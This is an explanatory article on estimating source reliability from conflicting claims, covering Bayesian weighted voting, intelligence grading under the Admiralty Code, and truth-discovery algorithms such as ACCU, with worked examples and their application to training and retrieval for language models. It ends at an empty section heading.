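# Estimating source reliability when training AI on conflicting claims

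## What does it mean to estimate a source's reliability, and where does AI need it?

Estimating a source's reliability means working out how likely that source is to be right. Courts do this with witnesses, and historians with chronicles. Intelligence services have written grading scales for it, and computer scientists have built algorithms that use millions of conflicting statements from websites and databases to score each source. AI needs these estimates because language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text whose writers contradict one another. Many also look things up in documents that disagree just as much.

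Sources contradict each other even on simple facts. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Google search for the height of Mount Everest, whose top results included 29,035 feet, 29,002 feet and 29,029 feet. The survey takes 29,029, which came from Wikipedia, to be true, although 29,035 occurred most often. Wikipedia also contains contradictions. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English edition, used a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements, and confirmed 23 conflicts (3.3 percent) by hand. The true rate is probably higher, since the search can miss some. In one of their examples, a table dates the dukedom of Châtellerault 23 years too early, to the year its recipient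 was born.

### Sources, claims and accuracy

A source is anything that makes a claim, such as a person, web page, website, publisher or sensor. A claim asserts that a data item, such as Barack Obama's nationality, has a particular value. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper on scoring web pages, defines a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives is correct. By this definition, a website with twelve facts, all correct, is more accurate than an encyclopedia with a million facts and some mistakes, because accuracy doesn't measure how much a source covers.

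A source's accuracy is an average over some range of questions, so it depends on which questions are included. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, use the example of a carpenter, who can say a good deal about types of wood and very little about neurosurgery. They call the capacity to give accurate information expertise, and separate it from trustworthiness, the intention to give it. A carpenter with surplus stock to sell may recommend a wood despite knowing it is wrong for the job. Error and deceit both lower a source's accuracy, so a single number cannot distinguish them. The distinction matters because an honest source's past record is a fair guide to its next claim on the same subject, whereas a dishonest source can be right for years on matters where it has nothing to gain.

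A very bad source can also be more useful than a mediocre one. If someone always lies when answering yes-or-no questions, the listener can simply believe the opposite. Answers chosen by flipping a coin are right half the time but carry no information. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, call a source like the liar anti-reliable, and they found that people do treat an unreliable source's support as evidence against a claim. Their 91 participants rated how convincing a claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. A reliable source raised the rating by 1.9 points on average, and an unreliable one lowered it by 0.7.

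Popularity and good style are easier to measure than reliability, and both can be mistaken for it. Dong and colleagues found that 14 of 15 gossip websites ranked in the top 15 percent of sites by PageRank, Google's link-based measure of prominence, while their estimate of factual accuracy placed all 15 in the bottom half. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers scored web pages for quality with an automatic classifier. They trained the classifier using chatbot conversations and a collection of plain-language explanations as examples of good pages, and a sample of general web text as examples of bad ones. Such a score measures how closely a page resembles a helpful explanation, so a clearly written page with a wrong date can still score well.

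Agreement with one's own views is partly legitimate evidence of a source's reliability. A stranger's claim that the Earth is flat is a good reason to trust the stranger less. In the probability models that Collins and colleagues discuss, an unexpected claim likewise lowers the estimate of the source's reliability while also shifting belief in the claim. But a listener whose prior belief is wrong will lower their trust in sources that could correct it. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show with a Bayesian model that two people can read the same evidence and end up further apart merely because they began with different views of who was reliable.

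### Weighing sources of known accuracy

Suppose five people answer a yes/no question, and we know how accurate each of them is. The two who answer yes have accuracy 0.9, and the three who answer no have accuracy 0.6. A majority vote gives no.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a different answer. Suppose a source with accuracy A is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no. It answers yes with probability A if the truth is yes, and with probability 1−A if the truth is no, so its yes multiplies the odds of yes by A/(1−A). That factor is 9 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 1.5 for an accuracy of 0.6. If the five people make errors independently, the factors multiply: 9 × 9 = 81 for yes, and 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 for no. The odds are 81 to 3.375, or 24 to 1, so yes has a probability of 0.96 even though most of the people said no.

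That figure assumes that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If yes had started with a probability of 0.01, the same testimony would raise it only to about 0.20, so even good sources can fail to establish a claim that is unlikely enough to begin with.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the calculation becomes a weighted vote in which a source with accuracy A has weight log(A/(1−A)). With natural logarithms, the weight is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6, so it takes six of the weaker sources, all agreeing, to overrule one of the stronger. A source that is right half the time has weight zero, and an anti-reliable source has a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the opposite. Raising accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 more than doubles the weight, so small errors in estimating the accuracy of the best sources can distort the vote considerably.

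Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the theorem behind this. When the two answers are equally likely in advance and the sources err independently, the vote with these weights is right at least as often as any other way of combining the answers. In their example, which uses the same group of five, the best single member is right 90 percent of the time, a simple majority 87.7 percent, and the weighted vote 92.7 percent. Here the weighted vote follows the two strong members when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't, which is how people with an accuracy of only 0.6 can improve on people with 0.9.

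A source's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on how accurate the other sources are. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three people with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, where the best rule is to follow the third person and ignore the others. If the first person's accuracy rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority vote.

Most data items have more than two possible answers, which makes agreement between sources stronger evidence that they are right. The basic model that Dong and colleagues describe assumes that there are n false values and that a source that errs is equally likely to give any of them. A source's weight is then log(nA/(1−A)). If the question in the five-person example has ten possible wrong answers and the three weaker people all give the same answer, the probability that the two stronger people are right drops from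 0.96 to about 0.71, because three people who err independently would seldom give the same wrong answer. A source can also be less accurate and still be useful. With ten false values, a source that is right only one time in ten still gets a small positive weight, since it gives the truth slightly more often than it gives any particular falsehood.

### Majorities and independence

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a famous defence of plain voting in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group whose members each answer a yes/no question correctly with the same probability. If that probability exceeds one half (competence) and the members' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows, counting odd sizes only, and approaches certainty. When each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time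 in a group of three and about 98 percent in a group of 101. If errors are independent but each member is right less than half the time, the probability that the majority is right falls toward zero as the group grows.

Independence here means that, given the truth, one source's errors don't help predict another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even voters who never meet can err together, because they share evidence, concepts, methods or circumstances. Similarly, three websites that have never read one another may all rely on the same faulty press release. Websites also copy one another, and *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, shows how copying can make a false value win a vote.

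If we take the press release as given, the three websites' remaining errors, such as misprints and misreadings, may well be independent. But whenever the press release is wrong, each website is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition fails and adding more websites makes a wrong majority more likely. The encyclopedia treats this tension between the two conditions as fundamental, and rejects the theorem's promise of near-certainty for very large groups. The weighted vote has the same problem because it also multiplies the factors as though the errors were independent. In an extreme example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is bound to be mistaken, but nobody knows which, so a unanimous verdict must be false.

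### The missing accuracies

All of this arithmetic requires knowing how accurate each source is, and usually nobody does. We need the true answers to measure how often a source is right, but we need to know which sources are usually right to pick the true answers out of conflicting claims. Li and colleagues treat this difficulty as central to their subject, since reliability is rarely known in advance and has to be estimated from the data.

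A source's reliability is sometimes easy to estimate because the true answers become known. Shapley and Grofman give the example of gold price predictions, which can be checked against the next day's trading to build a track record. Where no such record exists, they suggest having experts rate one another's competence and combining the ratings through a repeated calculation. Truth discovery algorithms estimate the sources' accuracies and the true answers together, from the claims alone. An anchor, meaning an outside check on even a few items or sources, can help these algorithms a great deal. But for most of what people write on the web, the true answer is never established.

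### Where language models meet the problem

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so a page that dates a dukedom to 1515 and a page that dates it to 1492 each shift the parameters towards the date they give, and a claim that appears on a thousand pages can shift them a thousand times.

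Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less text. The Olmo developers first trained their model on example requests with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which one was better, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and a program rewards success. Developers select or generate this material themselves, so they know much more about where it comes from than they do for web text. But when they hire people to label examples, the labellers still disagree, and Li and colleagues list such crowdsourced work among the uses of truth discovery.

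Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not change a model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or another collection and gives the model the question along with the passages it finds, and the model writes an answer from them. Those few passages may contradict each other, and the answer may depend on which ones the search returned. Semnani and colleagues found this problem in FEVEROUS, a set of claims that researchers use to test automatic fact-checking against Wikipedia. For 7.3 percent of the claims labeled "supported", another part of Wikipedia implied the opposite, so a checker that stopped at the first relevant article could return either verdict.

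Developers could use an estimate of reliability at several points in this process, starting with the choice of which documents to keep. They already discard most of what they collect. The Olmo team cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by removing spam, adult sites, text in other languages, very short and very long pages, and duplicates. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on a family of small models for phones and similar devices, reports similar filtering, with limits on language and length, quality filters carried over from earlier datasets, and a search for duplicates that removed 11.6 percent of the tokens. These filters do not check whether a page's claims are true. A reliability threshold could be added as another filter, although *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a large enough model, trained for long enough, predicted text best after training on the unfiltered pool.

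Developers also decide how often the model sees the documents they keep. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which a random number generator chooses whether the next document comes from the web, code, mathematics or some other collection, with probabilities the developers fixed beforehand. The Olmo team also varied exposure by quality score. One of their examples drops the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages and includes the top 5 percent seven times. Developers could use a score for factual accuracy in the same way.

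Labelling is a gentler option because it discards no documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting a document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90 percent of training, then omitting it. The model is trained to predict only the document, not the label. A reliability grade could go where the domain goes.

In retrieval, the system could weigh the passages before or while the model writes its answer. This case is the closest match to the five people and their yes/no question, because a few sources make claims about one data item and the system can either count their votes equally or weight each by log(A/(1−A)), where A is the source's accuracy. The system would need an accuracy for each website and a way to detect when, for example, three of its five passages are based on the same press release.

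## How do intelligence analysts grade sources and claims?

An intelligence officer with five conflicting reports has much the same problem as a retrieval system with five conflicting passages. Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Source Reliability and Information Credibility on Judgments of Information*, trace the usual method to the Second World War, when the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a two-character grade for incoming reports. A letter grades the source and a number grades the information. NATO, the Western military alliance, adopted this Admiralty Code in its intelligence doctrine, and the US Army used the same scales. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the army's labels:

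| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

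The letter summarises the source's track record. A NATO standard from 2003 describes an A source as "tried and trusted" and an E source as one that "has proved unworthy of any confidence". The number depends mainly on how well the claim fits what other sources have reported. It is 1 if a different source already supports the claim, and 5 if the claim contradicts earlier reports or departs sharply from the target's usual behaviour.

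F and 6 mean that the grader doesn't have enough information to judge, so they don't rank below E and 5. F is for a source with no history, such as a first-time informant, who may turn out to be excellent, while E is for a source with a record of being wrong. A claim gets a 6 when the grader has nothing to compare it with, and a 5 when other information contradicts it.

### Grading a report and reading the grade

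Suppose a dock worker who has sent mostly correct reports about a port for two years tells a naval officer that a convoy will sail on Thursday. The officer gives the source a B for that record. Aerial photographs show ships loading, which fits the claim, but no second source has mentioned Thursday. The officer therefore grades the information 2 rather than 1 and sends the report on as B2. Assigning this grade is called encoding. The analyst who receives the report may know nothing about the dock worker and must decode the grade by turning B2 back into a degree of belief.

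Suppose a source who has never been wrong reports that the port is empty, but photographs from the same morning show it full. The report is graded A5, with A for the excellent source and 5 for the improbable claim, and the grade alone doesn't show how to combine the two ratings. When Samet asked army captains how likely such graded reports were to be true, their answers averaged 0.81 for B2 and 0.38 for A5.

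### Separate grades and independent evidence

The US Army's field manual called for the source's letter grade and the claim's number grade to be independent. It makes sense to judge them separately, because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and an unreliable one can report something that three others confirm. But by Bayes' rule, the source's record is still evidence about whether its claim is true. Samet points out that, with no other information, the expected accuracy of a report equals the reliability of its source.

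Mixing the two judgements can lead an analyst to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the other evidence makes a Thursday sailing an even bet, and the dock worker is right nine times in ten. The dock worker's report multiplies the odds by 9, giving a probability of 0.9. If the officer includes the dock worker's record when choosing the number, the 2 already reflects this 0.9. An analyst who then treats the B as new evidence will multiply by 9 again, reaching odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99.

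The error disappears if the number covers only the evidence from elsewhere. The army comes close to this by defining the number as a rating of how likely the claim is to be true given "all other available information". But the label "probably true" sounds like an overall judgment that includes the source's reliability, and a busy officer may well use it that way.

Even graders who avoid this error will tend to give matching letters and numbers, because claims from reliable sources are more often true, and other sources are more likely to confirm a true claim than a false one. A correlation between the two grades is therefore weak evidence of careless grading.

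### How officers assign the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from a US Army field exercise in 1968. By Samet's account, fewer than half of the reports were graded. In 87 percent of the graded reports, the letter and number had the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on). B2 alone made up 74 percent of the grades, so readers could learn little from them.

The exercise may explain part of this. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, a summary of US Army laboratory and field research, note that such exercises rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages, so most of the reports may have deserved a B2. Irwin and Mandel (2019) suggested another explanation, that B2 is the safest grade for the person assigning it because it lets them mark the information as valuable without sounding overconfident or uncritical.

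Baker and Mace also compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave with the answers their school considered correct. The officers differed from the school about 15 percent of the time on the letter and 49 percent on the number. The gap suggests the number is much harder to set, although the school's answers were only the instructors' judgement. To set the number, an officer has to compare the claim with everything else they know about the subject, whereas the letter can rest on the source's existing record.

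Ringel and colleagues describe a trial of more detailed instructions, in the form of two flow charts that led the grader to a grade through yes-or-no questions. One chart followed the army manual and the other included suggestions from teachers at an intelligence school. Officers with a chart were neither faster nor more accurate than officers without one. The researchers concluded that an intelligence officer in the field wouldn't have time for the scheme even with every step laid out, and began to study direct estimates of probability instead.

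*The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978) examined how the two grades are related. According to Kelly and colleagues, it suggests that graders use a source's reliability as a cue to the credibility of the information, but not the reverse. The cue is legitimate if the grader has little else to go on, but it risks counting the source's reliability twice. Ignoring the reverse direction is also a problem, because an A source's grade should eventually change if other evidence contradicts several of its reports.

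### How readers interpret them

Samet tested how 37 army captains near the end of a military intelligence course read grades, in two sessions two weeks apart. Another 12 officers attended both sessions, but Samet excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent, so officers in general were probably less consistent than the results suggest.

In one task, the captains had to suppose that the enemy would attack one of two camps. Two reports named different camps, and the captains saw only the reports' grades, such as A3 and C1. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

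The probabilities they gave for each grade showed the same preference. Lowering the source grade by two letters reduced the average probability about as much as lowering the information grade by one number. A report that came from an unreliable source but was confirmed by others (E1) was given a probability of about 0.75, roughly twice that of A5. This is reasonable if the confirmation is real, because the claim then no longer depends on the unreliable source.

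The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on what each one meant. The average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, but their estimates of the probability that a report was true, given only that its source was "fairly reliable" (C), ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. An officer who grades a source C and an analyst who reads that grade can therefore follow the same manual and still misunderstand each other.

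Samet also tested whether the captains thought of the scales as independent. They were given a report's letter and estimated the probability that the report carried each of the six numbers. Ten captains gave every number the same probability, whatever the letter. This follows the manual literally, but implies that a completely reliable source is as likely to send improbable information as confirmed information. The other 27 expected the number to match the letter. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly make the two judgements independently.

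Those 27 captains also expected about as little from a source with no record (F) as from one with a bad record (E), although the Code defines the two grades quite differently. With the six probabilities adjusted to sum to one, they gave a report from an F source a 0.27 chance of carrying a 6, a 0.21 chance of a 5, and only a 0.09 chance of a 1. For a report from an E source, the chance of a 1 was 0.10.

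Individual captains may also have contradicted themselves. Kelly and colleagues credit Samet with comparing the reports that captains chose in the paired task to the probabilities they gave to the same grades. In a third of cases, the choice conflicted with the probabilities, or the probabilities were tied and so gave no reason for the choice. Samet's army report doesn't contain that figure, and it describes each captain's interpretation as relatively consistent. Both descriptions could be right if captains were more consistent when repeating a task than when switching to a different one.

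In 2023, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu examined whether readers have trouble when the letter and the number disagree. They asked small groups of intelligence analysts, 57 people in all, to judge the same grades twice. The analysts' two judgements were closer when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 and E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 and E1.

Kelly and colleagues repeated the test with 74 Canadian and British analysts, and then with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades with no report attached and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the information was to be accurate, how informative and trustworthy it was, and how likely they were to use it. They answered each question twice, except the one about trustworthiness.

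This time, judgements were most repeatable for grades that agreed moderately, such as A3. The results differed because the studies measured error differently. The 2023 measure tends to give lower error for answers near either end of the scale, where answers for A1 and E5 usually fall. Kelly and colleagues instead used a measure that mildly penalises extreme answers. When they applied it to the 2023 data, the average error was 0.20 for grades that agreed moderately, 0.23 for conflicting grades and 0.30 for matching ones, so matching grades no longer had an advantage.

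The result depends heavily on the measure, so neither study settles whether conflicting grades are harder to read. A fairer comparison uses C3, a matching grade that people also rate near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, the error was 0.16 for C3, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant.

In the new experiments, better letters and better numbers both raised every rating, and the number made more difference when the source was reliable. In ratings of accuracy, the letter and the number counted about equally. The only significant exception was that analysts rated E1 above A5, a much smaller preference for the number than Samet's captains had shown. One possible reason for the difference is that the later version of the scale labels grade 1 "completely credible", which doesn't mention other sources. Kelly and colleagues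 suggest another reason, that Samet described plausible events, such as an attack on a camp, while their own participants saw only the grades.

The letter affected ratings of trustworthiness more than the number did. Both analysts and members of the public rated A5 as more trustworthy than E1, even though the question was about the information, not the source. In both groups, perceived accuracy predicted whether people would use the information better than their other judgements did. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, but this is weak evidence about the value of training, since only 62 percent of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales.

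### What an automatic system could borrow

The two judgements are worth keeping separate. A retrieval system could store a running estimate of each website's accuracy and, separately, the evidence that other sources provide about each claim. It would combine them only when answering a question, which would prevent the double counting described above. Samet similarly recommended that the army give each report a single probability, based on all the available evidence, and keep a separate record of each source's performance, possibly divided by type of information.

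An "unknown" grade is also useful, provided that the system doesn't treat it as a low grade. A developer who converts the letters A to F into the numbers 1 to 6 would repeat the captains' mistake. Storing counts of each source's right and wrong claims avoids this. A website with no checked claims and a website that was right on 50 of 100 might both start with an estimate of 0.5, but the system should revise the first estimate much faster as new evidence arrives.

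The Code also depends on a record of where each piece of information came from. A grader can't justify a 1 without knowing that the confirming report has a different origin. Samet raises the problem of a few sources that confirm one another by reporting the same highly improbable item. The finished grade doesn't include that record, so an analyst who reads a 1 can't check whether it was justified. An automatic system can store the full record with the claim, including the press release or database that two websites both relied on.

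There is little reason to copy the verbal categories, because software can pass on a probability of 0.81 directly, while "probably true" leaves the reader to guess the number. The probabilities still have to be calibrated, which means that about 70 percent of the claims given a probability of 0.7 should turn out to be true. Samet expected people to find calibration difficult. A single letter grade also doesn't separate honest mistakes from deceit. Kelly and colleagues mention an alternative from Icard that classifies the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content as true, indeterminate or false. They suggest testing it against the Admiralty Code.

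A language model could assign the grades, and researchers have already given models a related task. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models' ratings of 2,302 news outlets with those of two news rating agencies, NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check. These ratings correspond only to the letter, since a reliable outlet can still publish a false story. Testing a model on both the letter and the number would require old reports whose truth is now known, along with what the grader could have known at the time. The experiments by Samet and by Kelly and colleagues don't provide this data, because their participants interpreted hypothetical grades that couldn't be checked against real outcomes.

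## How can reliability and truth be estimated together without an answer key?

A naval officer can check a dock worker's reports about convoys against whether the convoys later sail. Without such outcomes, truth discovery methods face a circular problem, because they have to estimate a source's reliability from the truth of its claims while estimating the truth of those claims from the reliability of their sources.

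The usual procedure alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the sources' reliability. It starts by treating all sources as equally accurate and working out which answers are most probable. It then scores each source by how often it gave those answers, works out the answers again with more weight on the better sources, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This doesn't help when there is only one question. If three sources give one answer and two give another, the first round selects the majority's answer, the second gives those three sources more weight because they gave it, and further rounds only reinforce the result.

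When the same sources answer many questions, their record on some questions can help show which sources to trust on the others. If three of five sources agree on one question but contradict each other on the next four, while the other two keep agreeing with each other, that record is a reason to doubt the three on the first question. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong and colleagues rely on this redundancy of information on the web to break the symmetry between estimating reliability and estimating truth.

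### From patient records to websites

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) considered patient records in which several observers may note different answers to the same question and nobody knows the right one. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates using expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that in this case alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating the error rates.

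Here the hidden values are the patients' true conditions and the parameters are the observers' error rates. Toloka, a crowdsourced data-labelling company, describes the two steps in its software documentation. The E-step uses the current error rates to compute the probability of each possible true answer for each item. The M-step treats those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the error rates from them. If a patient has a 0.9 probability of having a mild illness, an observer's answer of "severe" adds 0.9 to that observer's count of mild cases called severe. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". A round never makes the observed answers less probable under the model, though the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

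Their model gives each observer a table of error rates, so it can represent a doctor who often mistakes mild cases for moderate ones but never misses a severe one. With three possible answers, the table has six free numbers. The table works when every item has the same possible answers. Birthplaces and publication dates given by websites have no such shared list, and later methods mostly replaced the table with a single accuracy for each source.

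Web researchers came to the same problem from algorithms that rank pages by their links. Pasternack and Roth (2013), in *Latent Credibility Analysis*, call the resulting methods fact-finders. The simplest, Sums, adapts an algorithm named Hubs and Authorities: a source's trustworthiness is the sum of the belief in its claims, and the belief in a claim is the sum of the trustworthiness of its sources. A source can therefore gain trust merely by making more claims. In another method, Investment, each source divides its trust equally among its claims. The belief in a claim is the total trust it receives raised to the power 1.2, so a claim with twice the trust gets 2.3 times the belief. That belief is then divided among its sources as new trust, in proportion to what each put in. Pasternack and Roth object that such scores have no clear meaning. A score of 6, for example, doesn't show how often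 a source is right.

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, produces scores that look more like probabilities. It assumes that a claim is false only if every source making it is wrong, so the claim's score is one minus the product of those sources' chances of error. Suppose three sources with a trust of 0.8 give one answer and two equally trusted sources give another. The first answer gets 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 and the second gets 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, although at most one of them can be true. The formula ignores the sources that disagree. Yin, Han and Yu noticed that it was overconfident and added a factor to dampen the scores.

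### The ACCU model

In 2009, Dong and colleagues proposed ACCU, a model that counts the disagreement. Their version also looks for sources that copy one another. This section describes the version in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, which leaves out the search for copying.

ACCU extends the weighted vote to sources whose accuracy is unknown. In this model, a source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A and each of n false values with probability (1−A)/n. Its accuracy is the same on every item, and the sources err independently.

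Suppose a value v is true. The probability of the sources' claims about the item is then the product of A for each source that gave v and (1−A)/n for each source that gave another value. To compare candidate values, we can divide each value's product by the product of (1−A)/n over all the sources, which is the same for every value. This cancels the factors for sources that disagree with v and leaves a factor of nA/(1−A) for each source that supports it. The logarithm of that factor, ln(nA/(1−A)), is the source's vote. Adding the votes for v gives its score C(v), and the probability that v is true is e^C(v) divided by the sum of e^C over all n+1 possible values. A value that nobody gave has a score of zero, so it contributes 1 to that sum.

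The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each data item, use the current accuracies to compute the probability of each value.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accuracies stop changing.

Step 3 averages the probabilities of a source's values instead of counting how many were judged most probable, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. Pasternack and Roth derive the same rule for the simplest of their models. If every accuracy is equally plausible beforehand, the M-step of EM sets a source's accuracy to exactly this average. So without copy detection, the ACCU loop is EM with a single accuracy per source in place of Dawid and Skene's table.

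### Five websites and five bridges

Suppose five websites, S1 to S5, give the opening years of five bridges. Each bridge has ten possible wrong years. The algorithm isn't given the second column of this table.

| Bridge | True year | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | 1913 | 1936 |
| 2 | 1904 | 1904 | 1904 | 1914 | 1904 | 1907 |
| 3 | 1958 | 1958 | 1958 | 1953 | 1968 | 1958 |
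| 4 | 1887 | 1887 | 1887 | 1878 | 1889 | 1897 |
| 5 | 1972 | 1972 | 1972 | 1927 | 1927 | 1927 |

A majority vote gives the right year for the first three bridges. It picks 1887 for bridge 4 because no other year has more than one supporter, and it wrongly picks 1927 for bridge 5.

In round one every accuracy is 0.8, so each source contributes a factor of 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40, or a vote of ln 40 = 3.69. On bridge 5, 1927 gets 40³ = 64,000 and 1972 gets 40² = 1,600. The nine years that nobody gave add 1 each, for a total of 65,609. 1927 therefore has a probability of 64,000/65,609, or about 0.98, and 1972 has a probability of about 0.02.

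The estimates for the other bridges are better. On each of the first three, three sources give the true year and two each give a different wrong year, so the true year's probability is 64,000/(64,000 + 40 + 40 + 8) = 0.999. On bridge 4, the true year's probability is 1,600/(1,600 + 3 × 40 + 7) = 0.926, and each of the three wrong years gets 0.023.

Averaging these gives the new accuracies. S1 and S2 gave the true year every time, so each gets (3 × 0.999 + 0.926 + 0.024)/5 = 0.79. S3 gets 0.999 for bridge 1, almost 0 for bridges 2 and 3, 0.023 for bridge 4 and 0.975 for bridge 5, which averages to 0.40. S4 and S5 get the same.

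In round two, S1 and S2 each contribute a factor of about 37.5, and the other three sources each contribute 6.66 (both calculated from unrounded accuracies). On bridge 5, S1 and S2 now give the true year, 1972, a weight of 37.5², or about 1,404, while the other three give 1927 a weight of 6.66³, or about 295. The nine years that no source claimed have a weight of 1 each, so the probability of 1972 is 1,404/(1,404 + 295 + 9) = 0.82.

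| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1972 for bridge 5 | – | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| Accuracy of S1 and S2 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of S3, S4 and S5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The accuracies in each column come from that round's probabilities. The final ones are close to the true figures, since S3, S4 and S5 are right about one bridge in five.

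Round one follows the majority because every source's vote starts with equal weight. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows the same thing for a close relative of ACCU, applied to language models that give different answers to multiple-choice questions. Reliability can change an answer only from the second round onwards. It did so here because S3, S4 and S5 had scattered their errors on the first four bridges. If they had copied the same wrong years from one another throughout, the algorithm would have ranked them above S1 and S2.

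The reversal also depends on each source being about equally accurate on everything, which Li and colleagues call the source consistency assumption in their survey. If S3, S4 and S5 were sites about 1920s engineering with little coverage of older bridges, their mistakes on bridge 4 would be poor evidence of their accuracy on bridge 5.

### Choices that change the answer

The starting accuracy matters little in this example. With a start at 0.5, 1972 still wins, with a probability of 0.76 in round two. On yes/no questions, a start at 0.5 would be useless because every vote would be ln 1 = 0 and the estimates would never change. Also, if we swap every supposed truth on yes/no questions and replace each accuracy A with 1−A, the model fits the claims exactly as well as before. Starting above 0.5 selects the solution in which most sources are right more than half the time, which is an assumption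 the claims can't confirm.

The number of possible wrong answers, n, matters much more. With n = 100 instead of 10, 1972 reaches a probability of only 0.35 in round two and doesn't overtake 1927 until round three. With n = 1,000 it never does, and the probability of 1972, the right year, settles at about 0.07. The larger n is, the more weight the model gives to agreement, even among sources it rates poorly, because it assumes that all false values are equally common. But swapping the last two digits of 1972 is an easy slip, and three people could well make it independently. A variant called POPACCU drops this assumption and uses the frequencies in the data instead.

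The method can also become too confident in a source, as the last column of the results shows. Dong and colleagues warned in 2009 against giving a source an accuracy of exactly 1, since its vote would then be infinite, and they expected the averaging step to prevent this. In the example, averaging helps little, and S1's estimated accuracy reaches 0.9998 by round three, after only five bridges. Berti-Equille's method includes a prior, which works like a handful of imaginary past claims. If each site starts with four imaginary right answers and one wrong one, a site with a perfect record on five bridges gets (4 + 5)/10 = 0.9. The prior also slows the method, so the right year for bridge 5 doesn't overtake the wrong one until round four.

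Some patterns of claims give a truth discovery algorithm no basis for choosing between sources. In an example from a survey by Li and colleagues, three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya and only Source 2 says Hawaii, yet the survey's table shows truth discovery picking Hawaii. No method could reach that result from these claims alone. Source 2 is outnumbered once, on Obama, and Source 3 once, on George Washington. All three sources disagree on Mahatma Gandhi, and Sources 2 and 3 agree against Source 1 on the other three politicians. Sources 2 and 3 therefore have equivalent records, so any rule that accepted Source 2's lone claim about Obama would also have to accept Source 3's lone claim that Washington was born in Maryland.

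One known answer is enough to fix this. Suppose we know that Gandhi was born in Porbandar, as only Source 2 says, and hold the probability of that answer at 1 in every round. With ten false values and a starting accuracy of 0.8, ACCU still gives Kenya a higher probability than Hawaii in round two, 0.64 to 0.30. Hawaii leads by 0.49 to 0.44 in round three and reaches 0.63 in round four. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers has improved results in practice.

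### Why a source was wrong

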